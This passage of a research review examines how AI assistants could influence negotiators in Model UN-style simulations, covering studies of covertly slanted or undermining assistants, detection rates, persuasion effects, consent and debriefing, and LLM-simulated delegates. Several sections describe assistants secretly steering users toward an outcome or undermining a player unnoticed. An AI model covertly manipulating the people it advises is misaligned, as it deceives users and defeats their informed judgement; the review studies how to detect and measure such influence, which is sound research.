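The sample is very small. The reported agreement rate of 95.7% for people who negotiated with the AI matches 22 agreements in 23 negotiations. That would leave 20 people in the pairs, only ten of whom had the undermining assistant. Even if none of the ten noticed, the true detection rate could be as high as about 26%. Nobody negotiated without AI, and each undermined player faced an opponent with a helpful assistant, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from the bad advice. Still, the thesis shows that an assistant can mislead a player without being caught, which is reason enough to test for it in a larger study.

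A slanted assistant in a committee would be subtler than this. It might give Corland's player useful advice on everything except the choice between grants and loans. Researchers can measure detection by asking every player after the talks whether the assistant favoured an outcome, and which one. If 30% of players with the grants assistant say it favoured grants, but 25% of players with the neutral assistant say the same of theirs, few players in the first group detected the slant.

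An assistant's manner can also influence players, even when the assistant has no preferred outcome. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people prepare for a discussion about whether economic growth helps environmental protection. Participants prepared by talking to a chatbot that always disagreed, always agreed or gave arguments on both sides. Each participant then discussed the topic with a member of the research team, who followed a script and disagreed at first.

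Among people who talked to the opposing chatbot, 59% changed their stance, compared with 33% for the agreeing chatbot and 31% for the balanced one. Only the difference between opposing and balanced was statistically significant. Oddly, a third of people changed their stance after a chatbot agreed with everything they said. Some may have changed their minds just by thinking about the topic, but without a comparison group that didn't use a chatbot, it's unclear how many.

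In the discussion that followed, people who had used the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of the analysed exchanges, compared with 31% for those who had used the opposing one. This suggests that preparing with an assistant that agrees with them might make delegates more accommodating, at least in how they talk. But the statistical test treated 502 exchanges from 83 people as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result. The chatbots also ran on GPT-3.5, an old model. Song and colleagues measured changes of stance only before the human discussion, so they can't show whether the changes lasted through it.

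An assistant that always disagrees would push Avara and Corland in opposite directions, because they start on opposite sides. In a committee, the members would seem to converge, and the assistant would seem to have no default lean.

### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

The experiment by Velez and colleagues gives some idea of how strong covert influence could be. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other users had an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

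Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while one open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point shift could be due to chance, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. On a more precise measure that combined three questions, Velez and colleagues found that covert persuasion had a small but statistically significant effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

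Much of the explanation is that the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to discuss basic income. It mentioned the policy in about 3.4% of conversations with users in the covert group, and four in ten of those users never saw a mention. When the chatbot did bring it up, its sentences about the policy totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

Delegates in a committee talk to the assistant about the same issue it is slanted on, so it has a chance to steer them in nearly every conversation. The 1-point result therefore probably understates the risk. The 21-point result may overstate it, because the participants had no role brief to defend and answered immediately after the conversation.

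A smaller test in the same project may be a better guide because, as in a committee, the topic was certain to come up and the slant was hidden. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions to be either positive or balanced. The positive version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

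In the main experiment, users who received covert persuasion rated the chatbot about 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Voo's result, because a small rise in average suspicion doesn't mean that many people could tell what the chatbot was steering them to believe.

### When influence is bad

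An assistant can influence people by giving them good information. If it explains that loans will bankrupt Avara and the committee switches to grants, few people would call that manipulation. Researchers who find that an assistant shifted a decision therefore need a standard for judging whether it did so by manipulation.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing an AI's influence with that of deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answer questions about policy, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then answer the same questions again. People who disagree about a policy may still accept this as a fair way to change someone's mind, so they could judge the AI's influence without first agreeing on which answer is right.

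Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 people in the United States each talk to one of six AI models. Three quarters discussed one of 12 policy topics, and the rest discussed travel. The researchers then compared the average change of opinion on 65 proposals with the changes in four earlier deliberative polls.

Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. This pattern did not appear among people who had talked about travel, so the effect came from discussing the policies. The six models had very similar effects on opinions, even though participants rated the conversations quite differently.

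In the polls, the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by an average of 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but it hardly changed after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

They describe this correlation as evidence that the models' influence was broadly desirable. That is a reasonable first impression, but a correlation can miss some kinds of steering. Suppose support for three proposals changed by +1, 0 and −1 points in the polls. An AI that changed it by +2, +1 and 0 would correlate perfectly with the polls, although it raised support for every proposal by an extra point. A model could also match the polls on 64 proposals and mislead people on the one its developer cared about.

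Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Somebody has to choose the briefing material for a deliberative poll, and an old poll may not reflect new facts. All the data came from the United States, and an AI might sometimes have a better influence than the poll did. They recommend examining large differences individually and advise against training models to match the polls.

The standard fits role-play poorly because players aren't meant to follow their own views. A citizen in a deliberative poll who hears a good argument for grants should be free to support them, but Corland's player can't if the brief rules them out. An assistant that persuaded the player to switch could do well on DeliberationBench while making the player worse at representing Corland.

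Checking that participants keep to their briefs isn't enough either. In the flood-fund scenario with points, an assistant could nearly always lead committees to the loans deal without making anyone break their brief, but Avara would score 30 points fewer than under the grants deal.

A better standard is whether the party described in the brief would still accept the deal if it knew how the assistant had influenced the talks. Researchers could approximate this after the vote by showing players the assistant's instructions and the best arguments for the other deal, then asking whether their country would vote the same way. Some players may switch out of annoyance or refuse to switch out of pride, so players with the neutral assistant should also see the other side's arguments. Researchers can then compare how many in each group switch.

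For comparison, researchers could borrow the idea behind deliberative polls and give a few committees without AI much more time, balanced briefings and access to human experts. The neutral assistant's 55% would look less worrying if these committees paid out 57% of the fund as grants than if they paid out 45%. But this would be only a rough guide, since longer negotiations may simply favour the most persistent players.

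### Consent and debriefing

Testing a secretly slanted assistant means misleading the participants, at least for a few hours. Researchers can reduce the deception without revealing the design. Velez and colleagues told people before the study that they might see persuasive information. A committee study could tell everyone, "Some participants will have an AI assistant, and some assistants may favour particular outcomes." That statement is true in all four conditions and doesn't tell participants which one they are in.

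The warning might make players more suspicious than ordinary users, so the study could underestimate steerability. That limitation is reasonable to accept because the warning makes players' consent meaningful. If the researchers are worried about it, they can vary the warning's prominence in a pilot and see whether players follow the assistant's advice less often when the warning is more prominent.

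The slant should have limits. An assistant can emphasise the advantages of loans without inventing facts or hiding a party's minimum from its own player. Voo's undermining assistant gave one participant harmful advice, which is harder to justify when a milder slant would answer the question.

Real stakes make a hidden slant harder to justify. In the charity experiment, participants' choices determined real donations, and Parisi and colleagues told them whenever an AI was present. If a researcher repeated it with deliberately slanted facilitators, the slant could take money away from a charity. Using points, or fixing the donations in advance, would avoid this. For similar reasons, a school shouldn't base grades or awards on committees in which some students had a slanted assistant. Students also need a real chance to refuse, which can be difficult when the researcher is their teacher. Younger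 students will usually need a parent's permission.

After the talks, the researchers should tell each player which assistant they had, show them its instructions and give them the strongest arguments for the outcome it opposed. Players should then be able to withdraw their data. If the committees meet at different times, a full explanation after the first session could spoil the later ones, so the researchers may have to wait until the last committee finishes. They should keep the delay short, because the effect of the social media conversations was still measurable after three weeks.

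Explaining the influence to players in the debriefing may not undo all of it. Using an invented country helps because few players will form strong feelings about Avara, but they may still leave with a different opinion of grants and loans. The researchers can ask players for their own opinions again after the debriefing and a few weeks later, and send everyone more balanced information if the slanted groups still differ.

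## How far student players stand in for real delegates

Most negotiation research uses students, according to Artinger and colleagues, who study how entrepreneurs negotiate. Only a small fraction covers professionals, such as salespeople and corporate property negotiators. They get better results than novices on comparable tasks, but the framing of a task also influences them. Many of the AI experiments used people recruited online, who may resemble diplomats even less than keen Model UN delegates do.

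The table lists the main differences between a student committee and real talks, and the mistake each would probably cause if a researcher applied the student result directly to diplomats. The listed mistakes are mostly predictions, because hardly anyone has tested them.

| Difference | Students compared with delegates | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | They know less about the topic, so they have less to check advice against | Overstating steering |
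| Instructions from a capital | They can change position without asking anyone | Overstating convergence |
| Real stakes | They lose nothing if a clause turns out badly, so they check less | Overstating steering |
| Prizes for performance | They have a reason to defend a distinctive position in public | Understating convergence |
| Years with the same counterparts | They know little about each other, so the assistant's guesses about the other side are worth more | Overstating convergence |
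| Time pressure | They have hours instead of weeks, which leaves less time to check advice but also less time to ask for it | Could go either way |
| Skill with AI | They may be more used to chatbots, but have no staff to build or check a tool | Could go either way |

More of these differences are likely to make a simulation overstate the AI's effect than understate it, but counting them doesn't give the overall bias because some may matter much more than others. A ministry's instructions could outweigh everything else in the table, or hardly matter on a topic the ministry doesn't care about.

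### West Point cadets and wrong advice

The best recent evidence on expertise and training comes from the military. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. The cadets took part in May 2025. The public sample came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, from which the researchers kept only people aged 25 or under who had been to university.

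Each person had to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to be misled. They switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These are shares of all such trials, including those where the advice was correct. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, AI background and skill at the task, they estimated rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

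The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how reliable the adviser was. They changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The public's rates were nearly the same in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%).

Training may not be the whole explanation. In the practice rounds, before anyone received advice, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, about what they would get by guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The cadets were also mostly men, all attended one American institution, and answered three years after the public did, when chatbots had become common.

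Kahn and colleagues report that the public and the cadets rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 45.1% and 44.4% of trials. These figures are probably too high. They are supposed to cover only advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but the number of trials is about what one would expect if they covered all the easier rounds with AI advice. If they did, people who were already right and had no reason to switch were counted as rejecting the advice.

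If diplomats resemble the cadets, a student committee might make a slanted assistant look twice as influential as it would be with real delegates. But the cadets were judging whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, which has a right answer and doesn't require anyone else's agreement. Advice that Corland should accept a UN agency can be bad for Corland without being visibly wrong, so training may offer less protection. The cadets were also students. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with mid-career and senior officers, who might do better or worse.

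### Elites and ordinary people

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 162 comparisons from paired political experiments, run on both the public and elites such as politicians, officials and military officers. The effect differed significantly between the two groups in only 19 comparisons, or 11.7%. This seems to suggest that ordinary people are a good substitute for elites.

*Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) confirmed the basic result but questioned what it means, because elites and the public will appear to respond alike if an experiment affects neither group. After removing unsuitable comparisons and combining similar ones, Guntermann and Lenz found significant differences in 21 of the 90 that remained. The groups differed in 12 of the 28 treatments that clearly affected the public (43%) and in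 19 of the 30 that clearly affected elites (63%).

The 63% figure probably exaggerates the problem. Elite samples are often small, so a treatment effect may reach significance in one partly because chance inflated it. That inflation also widens the gap with the public. Still, where there was an effect to compare, its size often differed between elites and the public.

The closest comparison to Model UN comes from the 2015 Paris climate conference. *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* (2017) reports on 217 policymakers, more than half of them active negotiators, who estimated how much the world would warm by 2100 and then saw forecasts from climate models. The researchers repeated the experiment with 140 MBA students who had trained to play a country in a climate negotiation.

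The students and policymakers started with similar expectations, but the students moved closer to the models' forecasts. The policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier beliefs. They responded more to the forecasts when they saw each model's estimate as well as the overall range, but the format made no difference to the students.

A study that used only the students would therefore have overstated how much the forecasts influence people and missed the effect of the format. The advice came from climate models, and delegates might treat a chatbot's advice differently. But the result is a good reason not to assume that an effect missing among students is also missing among delegates.

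### Do role-plays end the way real conflicts do?

Some evidence suggests that student role-plays can reproduce real decisions. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. Groups made up mostly of students acted out each conflict and picked the decision they had reached from a list. Other people, including 21 game theorists, read the same material and predicted the decision without role-playing. The role-plays matched the real decision 64% of the time, compared with 37% for the game theorists, 28% for the other readers and 27% for a random choice.

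In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) dropped one case in which the opposing parties didn't interact and added three others. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for all eight cases.

| Conflict | Random choice | Students who only read | Game theorists | Role-plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
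| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telecoms takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria's dispute over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

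The water dispute, which Saudi Arabia tried to mediate, is the closest to a Model UN topic. Nine of its ten role-plays ended the same way as the real talks.

Interaction seems to matter more than expertise. In Green and Armstrong (2004), *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, experts who relied on judgement alone were little better than novices at predicting the outcomes of eight conflicts. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, asked naval postgraduates and second-year students to think through each party's role in nine conflicts, but this did not improve their accuracy. When novices acted out the same nine conflicts, they matched the real decision 60% of the time.

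Two of the 22 groups in Green's nurses' dispute consisted of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators, managers and mediators. Most of the other groups finished within an hour, but neither experienced group had reached a deal after an hour and a half. When asked what would have happened if they had continued, both chose the real outcome. Two groups are weak evidence, but they suggest that a session long enough for students may be too short for professionals. The measured benefit of an assistant that speeds up agreement would then depend on whether students or professionals took part.

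### Objections to the choice of conflicts

Other researchers suggested that some types of conflict might suit game theorists better than the ones Green had chosen. Green therefore selected the three new cases from types that game theorists had tried to forecast. The game theorists averaged 39% on the new cases, up from 26% on the earlier ones, but the role-plays averaged 63%.

Another concern is that researchers pick interesting conflicts, which may be interesting because their outcomes are hard to guess. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) tested this by splitting Green's first six cases into the three easiest and the three hardest. Compared with unaided judgement, role-playing reduced errors by 48% in the easy cases and 50% in the hard ones. This is mildly reassuring, but somebody had already selected all six conflicts, so the result can't show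 how role-plays would do on a random sample of disputes.

Hindsight bias is harder to rule out. Some of the people who wrote the case descriptions already knew the outcome and could have unintentionally emphasised the facts that led to it. This is a bigger problem for the 62% figure than for the comparison between methods, because everyone predicted from the same descriptions.

Armstrong was also not a neutral judge. He had supplied much of the earlier role-play data, and he says he told Green that the 2002 paper would be accepted if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers. Green acknowledges that eight conflicts is a small sample.

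Even if role-plays predict decisions well, they may not predict the effect of AI, which is the difference between decisions made with and without it. Suppose student committees choose grants 70% of the time without AI and 80% with it. If real delegates would choose grants 40% of the time without AI and 50% with it, the students predict the delegates' decisions poorly, but the study still gets the AI's effect right, at 10 percentage points. If delegates would choose grants 70% of the time with or without AI, the students without AI match them exactly, but the study would find a 10-point effect that delegates would not show. Green and Armstrong's work makes student role-plays more credible as models of negotiation, but it doesn't validate them as tests of AI.

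### What negotiators report about using AI

The Bonn meeting in July 2025 involved real negotiators but produced little evidence about outcomes. In the World Economic Forum article, the start-up's founders report feedback collected afterwards: 91% of participants found insights they would otherwise have missed, empathy rose by 35% and coordination time fell by 60%. The article doesn't give the number of participants or the baseline for the 60%, and it mentions no measurement of private positions.

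The negotiators were also preparing together, and the project aimed to help them align, so they were more like a bloc agreeing on a common position than a committee whose members have conflicting briefs. One participant, from Ghana's environment agency, said the tool made compromise easier by helping users understand their own position and those of others. This explanation is plausible and resembles the one Li and colleagues gave for their reflection chatbot. But faster alignment is good for the nine countries only if they still raised the issues on which they differed.

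For *Diplomacy in the AI Era*, a master's thesis at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Foloppe (2025) interviewed three experts and a diplomat from each of six small missions to the UN in Geneva: Andorra, Barbados, the Central African Republic, Latvia, Malta and Nauru. Each mission had five diplomats or fewer. The diplomats used AI, or saw a use for it, mainly in summarising meetings they couldn't attend, drafting speeches and finding possible partners.

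All nine interviewees thought AI could help small delegations get better results, although the Latvian diplomat doubted that it would help them reach a compromise in difficult situations. They disagreed about whether it would make negotiations fairer. The diplomats from Barbados and Nauru expected it to reduce the imbalance of power, but the other four diplomats did not. Large delegations can use AI too, and have more money and staff to get the most from it. Foloppe concludes that AI could make small delegations more effective and still widen the gap between them and large ones.

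This evidence is opinion, and only about a fifth of the missions Foloppe contacted agreed to take part, so those that did may have been unusually interested in AI. But the interviews are useful for designing a better study. An ordinary Model UN committee can't show the gap widening, because each country has about the same number of players. Researchers could give Avara one player and Corland three, then compare committees where everyone has AI with committees where nobody does. If Corland's advantage in points is larger with AI, equal access has widened the gap.

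The interviews also suggest how to simulate a delegation's capital. Because of the time difference, officials in Barbados can't help their delegates during morning talks in Geneva, and officials in Nauru can't help theirs in the afternoon. In a study, someone could play the ministry, answer questions only at certain times and decide whether to approve any change to a red line.

A ministry's instructions may leave delegates more freedom than expected. Foloppe writes that few diplomats would significantly change their position because of an AI's predictions about other countries. But in the thesis's summary of the answers, the diplomats from Malta, Latvia and Barbados all said such predictions could influence their position, though the Maltese diplomat was referring to low-priority topics. Researchers could therefore have the ministry in the simulation give strict instructions on some issues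 and loose ones on others, and test whether the assistant has more influence where the instructions are loose.

### What may transfer, and what probably won't

A student study can show that an effect exists in some human groups, but whether it would occur among delegates depends on its cause. If players' proposals become alike because everyone asks the same model, the same could happen among delegates who rely on the same few products. This is at least plausible in Geneva, because most of the diplomats Foloppe interviewed used commercial tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. The effect may disappear among experts, however, if it arises because students know nothing about flood insurance.

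The direction of the effect is somewhat less certain. An assistant that favours grants would probably push delegates the same way as students if both groups used the same model in a similar way. But experienced delegates might notice the bias and correct for it, or even overcorrect.

The size is the least likely to transfer, because it depends on several things that differ between the groups. As a rough approximation:

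average shift = share who consult the assistant × share of those who follow it × how far a follower moves

Suppose 80% of students consult an assistant about the size of the flood fund, half of those students follow its advice, and those who follow it raise their preferred figure by $10 billion. The average shift across all students is $4 billion. If 60% of delegates consult it, a quarter of those delegates follow its advice, and their instructions allow them to move by only $4 billion, the average shift across all delegates is $0.6 billion. The direction and mechanism are the same, but the students' average shift is almost seven times as large.

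These numbers are invented, and the formula ignores what delegates pass on to each other. It is still useful because researchers can measure each part separately. They could survey diplomats to find out how many consult AI, and use a short individual exercise to measure how often they follow its advice. That would give a rough estimate of the size of the effect without convening whole committees.

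### Checks that would raise confidence

The most valuable check would be to repeat a study with serving diplomats. They are hard to recruit, so the repeat study should focus on the largest effect. In the earlier example, assistants slanted towards grants and those slanted towards loans produced outcomes 12 percentage points apart, with a standard deviation of 10 points across committees. With 12 committees of diplomats for each slant, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 points, and the study would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point effect.

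That takes 96 diplomats in committees of four. If a fifth of those invited accepted, as with Foloppe's much shorter interviews, the researchers would have to approach nearly 500. A study of that size could confirm that the effect exists and find its direction, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a 12-point effect from a 6-point one. Retired diplomats would be easier to recruit, though they may be less familiar with current AI tools. Language models could play the delegates far more cheaply, but, like students, they are doubtful substitutes for diplomats.

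To vary the stakes without recruiting diplomats, researchers could pay some committees a small bonus for points and others a much larger one, or require some players to defend the deal afterwards before an official who knows their brief. If the assistant's influence shrinks as the stakes rise, it will probably be smaller still in real talks. Money alone may be too weak a test, because a review of ten studies cited by Armstrong found little evidence that financial incentives make people's forecasts more accurate. Having to justify a decision may matter more.

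Running a simulation over several weeks would give players time to learn each other's habits, consult a ministry and discover when the assistant is wrong. The AI's effect might fade as players become more sceptical, or grow as they come to rely on it, and a one-day study could not detect either change. The researchers should keep the same players together and ask for their private positions after every session. They should also recruit extra committees, because more players are likely to drop out.

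Finally, researchers need to repeat a study as models change. Pozniak and Sania argue that strong results from a single test are not enough in foreign policy, partly because developers keep updating their models. A new model might give better advice, be biased in the opposite direction or be harder to slant. If the repeat also uses new players, the researchers should run some committees with the original model, so that they don't mistake an effect of the new players for an effect of the new model. This is easiest if the original model is open-weight, because they can store it and run it themselves, whereas a company may have withdrawn a commercial model.

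## Replacing the players with language models

A study with 126 human committees of four needs 504 people. Language models can play the delegates instead. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one simulated group discussion at about three yuan, or 42 US cents. At that price, 126 committees would cost about $53.

The researcher first writes a persona prompt for each country, which specifies whom the model represents. For a negotiation, each simulated player also needs a private role brief. On each turn, a program sends one player's brief and the recent discussion to the model and adds the reply to the record. At the end, the program collects a vote from every player, and it can also collect their private positions.

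Longer personas don't necessarily make the players more varied. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, asked seven models 100 open-ended questions and found that a single sentence giving the speaker's occupation produced most of the gain in variety. Adding details such as age and location did not consistently increase variety and reduced it in some models. Asking for diverse perspectives had little effect, as did raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random. But these personas had no conflicting interests to defend, so a role brief with red lines may well add more variety.

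The main danger is that simulated players may converge or drop their positions even without an assistant. Suppose human flood-fund committees finish 2.4 points apart on the grants scale without AI and 2.0 points apart with it. If simulated players finish 0.3 points apart without an assistant, an assistant can cause almost no further convergence. If they never change their positions, every assistant will look harmless. And if the players and the assistant run on the same model, committees without an assistant will already share the model's default lean, which could hide that lean in the assistant. Using different models may not fully solve this, since their answers are often similar.

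### Simulated delegates who change sides

Two studies from 2024 showed how serious the problem was at the time. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, gave GPT-3.5 agents national identities and removed those whose answers didn't fit their country's survey results. The remaining agents discussed survey questions in groups of five, such as whether Ukraine should join the EU, and each answered in private before and after the discussion.

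Even when instructed to defend their views, agents who started alone against four others changed their private answer 46% of the time, usually to the group's answer. Some of this was noise, because 15% of agents changed their answer even when all five had started in agreement. Having one ally made little difference, since 44% of agents in a minority of two still changed. In classic experiments with people, a single ally greatly reduces conformity. The first speaker sometimes switched sides after learning only who else was in the group. In collaborative discussions, an agent claimed the wrong nationality in about one in 200 messages.

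Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared simulated teams with 214 national security experts in a wargame about a US–China crisis near Taiwan. Their choices overlapped a good deal. For example, GPT-4 chose 10 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. But the simulated team members rarely disagreed, even when told to discuss their options, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's choices. Players like these would be useless for studying role fidelity, because their briefs barely affect what they do.

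Newer models are better at taking up a position, but some still drift from it during discussion. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports that, without discussion, all five models tested with committed personas kept every agent on its assigned side. With discussion, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents still held their positions. The spread of opinion fell by about a third among GPT-5.6 Sol agents and by more than half among Claude Opus 5 agents, some of which changed sides. GPT-4.1 is the oldest of these four models, so researchers can't assume the latest model will be the best at holding an assigned position.

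A more recent counterpart to the wargame comparison, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of US students in four role-plays, including one on the Arctic and one on Taiwan. The models matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would have matched 17% to 33% of the time.

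The fall in agreement between rounds makes the models look worse than it should, because the role-play with the highest agreement, about a wildfire, had only one round and so raised only the first-round figures. Judging by the number of decisions, only one student group made each choice, so nobody knows how often a second group would have agreed with the first.

Simulated groups also lose ideas that only one member has. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human group chats about a logic puzzle with chats among three AI agents. The human chats averaged 28 turns, and the agents' chats averaged 5 to 13, depending on the models. The agents followed the majority more often and settled on an answer sooner. When only one member had chosen an option at the start, people nearly always brought it up, but agents often didn't. The models were fairly small,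 and the puzzle had a correct answer. But if simulated delegates behaved the same way, Belsund's insurance pool might drop out of the discussion even in a committee with no assistant.

### Negotiators who almost never agree

Simulated players can also fail by refusing to settle. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) had five agents negotiate a regulation in three scenarios. Two were about limits on banks' trading, and in one of these the industry was united. The third was about who should lose electricity first in an emergency.

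Each agent had a private brief with ranked objectives and red lines. On its turn, it saw the last five turns, chose to support, oppose, concede, make a counterproposal or leave, and gave a short reason. After 15 turns, a public authority decided anything still unresolved.

A fixed rule classified each outcome using the last ten turns. A compromise required concessions in at least 30% of those turns, from at least two agents. A consensus required support or concessions in at least 80% of them, including every turn in the final round. Anything else counted as no agreement.

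Andric tested the agents in three conditions. In the first, they answered directly. In the second, they used the model's built-in reasoning mode, in which it works through the problem privately before answering. In the third, they had no reasoning mode but kept a private notebook with five headings, including their own concessions, the other side's concessions and the open issues. The table shows how many of 45 negotiations ended in agreement.

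| Model | Direct answers | Built-in reasoning | Notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | No such mode | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Without the notebook, 314 of 315 negotiations ended without agreement. Reasoning changed how some agents bargained, but not the result. GPT-5.2 agents with reasoning made a counterproposal on every one of their 675 turns. DeepSeek agents looked much more human, especially in the electricity scenario, where they softened their positions in 14 of 15 negotiations and never followed the same sequence of moves twice. All 15 still ended without a deal, and in each one at least one agent was rejecting a core demand in the final turns, so a researcher who checked only for varied behaviour would have missed the problem.

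Andric explains this by distinguishing a solver, which looks for the best move, from a sampler, which reproduces the range of things people might do. Making a model a better solver doesn't necessarily make it a better sampler. Counterproposals are easy to defend on any single turn, but if every player keeps making them, the group never reaches a deal.

It is less clear why the notebook helped. Agents still failed to agree when Andric gave them more room to write, a notebook with different headings, or space for free-form private notes. A ready-made summary of everyone's concessions didn't help either, so the agents apparently had to write the negotiation notes themselves.

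The notebook didn't make the agents realistic. With it, Gemini agents went from never agreeing to agreeing 96% of the time, nearly always by compromise. Testing an assistant on simulated players could therefore be seriously misleading. An assistant that told these agents to write down each concession might appear to make a large difference, but it might not help people who could already remember the concessions.

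The rules may explain some of the deadlock. The five agents shared fifteen turns, about three each, and faced no penalty for letting the authority decide. Andric responds that simple scripted players, who conceded more readily as time ran out, reached agreement in 14 of 15 negotiations, which proves that the rules allowed agreement. But the scripted players had no objectives or red lines to protect, so their result doesn't prove that conceding was sensible for the parties in the briefs. Having people play the same scenarios would be a much better test, but Andric didn't do that.

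### Predicting experiments with human groups

Zhu and colleagues did have human results to compare with, because they simulated three foreign-policy experiments that Joshua Kertzer and colleagues had published in 2022. The first tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved. The second tested whether deaths in a military incident make people more likely to suspect hostile intent. The third tested whether people think less of a proposal when it comes from an adversary.

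In 406 of the human groups, members discussed the question as equals, and in 365 they advised a leader who made the decision. Zhu and colleagues replaced each person with a GPT-4o agent whose persona came from a real participant's survey answers. The agents discussed the question in a chat and then gave their final answers privately.

The table shows whether the simulation led to the same conclusion as the human experiment, taking statistical significance into account. It also shows how much group members disagreed afterwards, measured as the average variance of their final answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

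| Experiment | Group | Same conclusion? | Disagreement among people | Disagreement among agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives lost or saved | Equals | Yes | 0.130 | 0.203 |
| Lives lost or saved | With a leader | Yes | 0.142 | 0.178 |
| Deaths and hostile intent | Equals | No, the agents' effect was not significant | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| Deaths and hostile intent | With a leader | Yes | 0.036 | 0.015 |
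| Adversary's proposal | Equals | Yes | 0.042 | 0.013 |
| Adversary's proposal | With a leader | No, the agents' effect went the other way | 0.042 | 0.012 |

The simulated effect had the same direction as the human one in five of the six comparisons. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because random guessing would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time. The published results may also have been in GPT-4o's training data. The simulation was worse at predicting effect sizes, which differed significantly from the human results in three of the six comparisons.

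The results for disagreement matter more for a study of convergence. Agents disagreed more than people did in the first experiment, but only about 30% to 60% as much as people in the other two. Because the error changes direction from one topic to another, researchers can't correct for it with a single adjustment. The figures are also incomplete, because only 54% of the eligible pairs of human and simulated groups had a usable answer from every agent.

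Transcripts from the second experiment suggest one reason for the mismatch. The agents kept returning to the phrase "without further information" in the scenario and treated it as an instruction to be cautious, so the deaths had little influence on them. The simulation also failed to predict which kinds of people would respond most strongly. Six of the human effects varied significantly with a personal trait, such as ideology, and the agents reproduced none of these patterns. A researcher therefore couldn't use a simulation like this to predict which delegates an assistant is most likely to influence.

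### Predicting a vote and holding a position

Security Council votes seem to offer a good test of role fidelity, since the countries' actual votes are on record. In *UNSC-Bench*, Nangia, Gokrani and Lazzaroni (2026) gave 26 models 469 draft resolutions from 1947 to 2025. They told each model that it represented one of the five permanent members and asked it to vote yes, no or abstain, with reasons. When they assigned no country, the models they tested voted yes on 70% to 99% of the drafts.

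Simple accuracy would be a poor measure here. France voted yes 80% of the time, so a model that always voted yes would be 80% accurate without knowing anything about France. Nangia and colleagues therefore calculated a separate score for each kind of vote and averaged the three:

score for "no" votes = 2 × correctly predicted "no" votes ÷ (predicted "no" votes + actual "no" votes)

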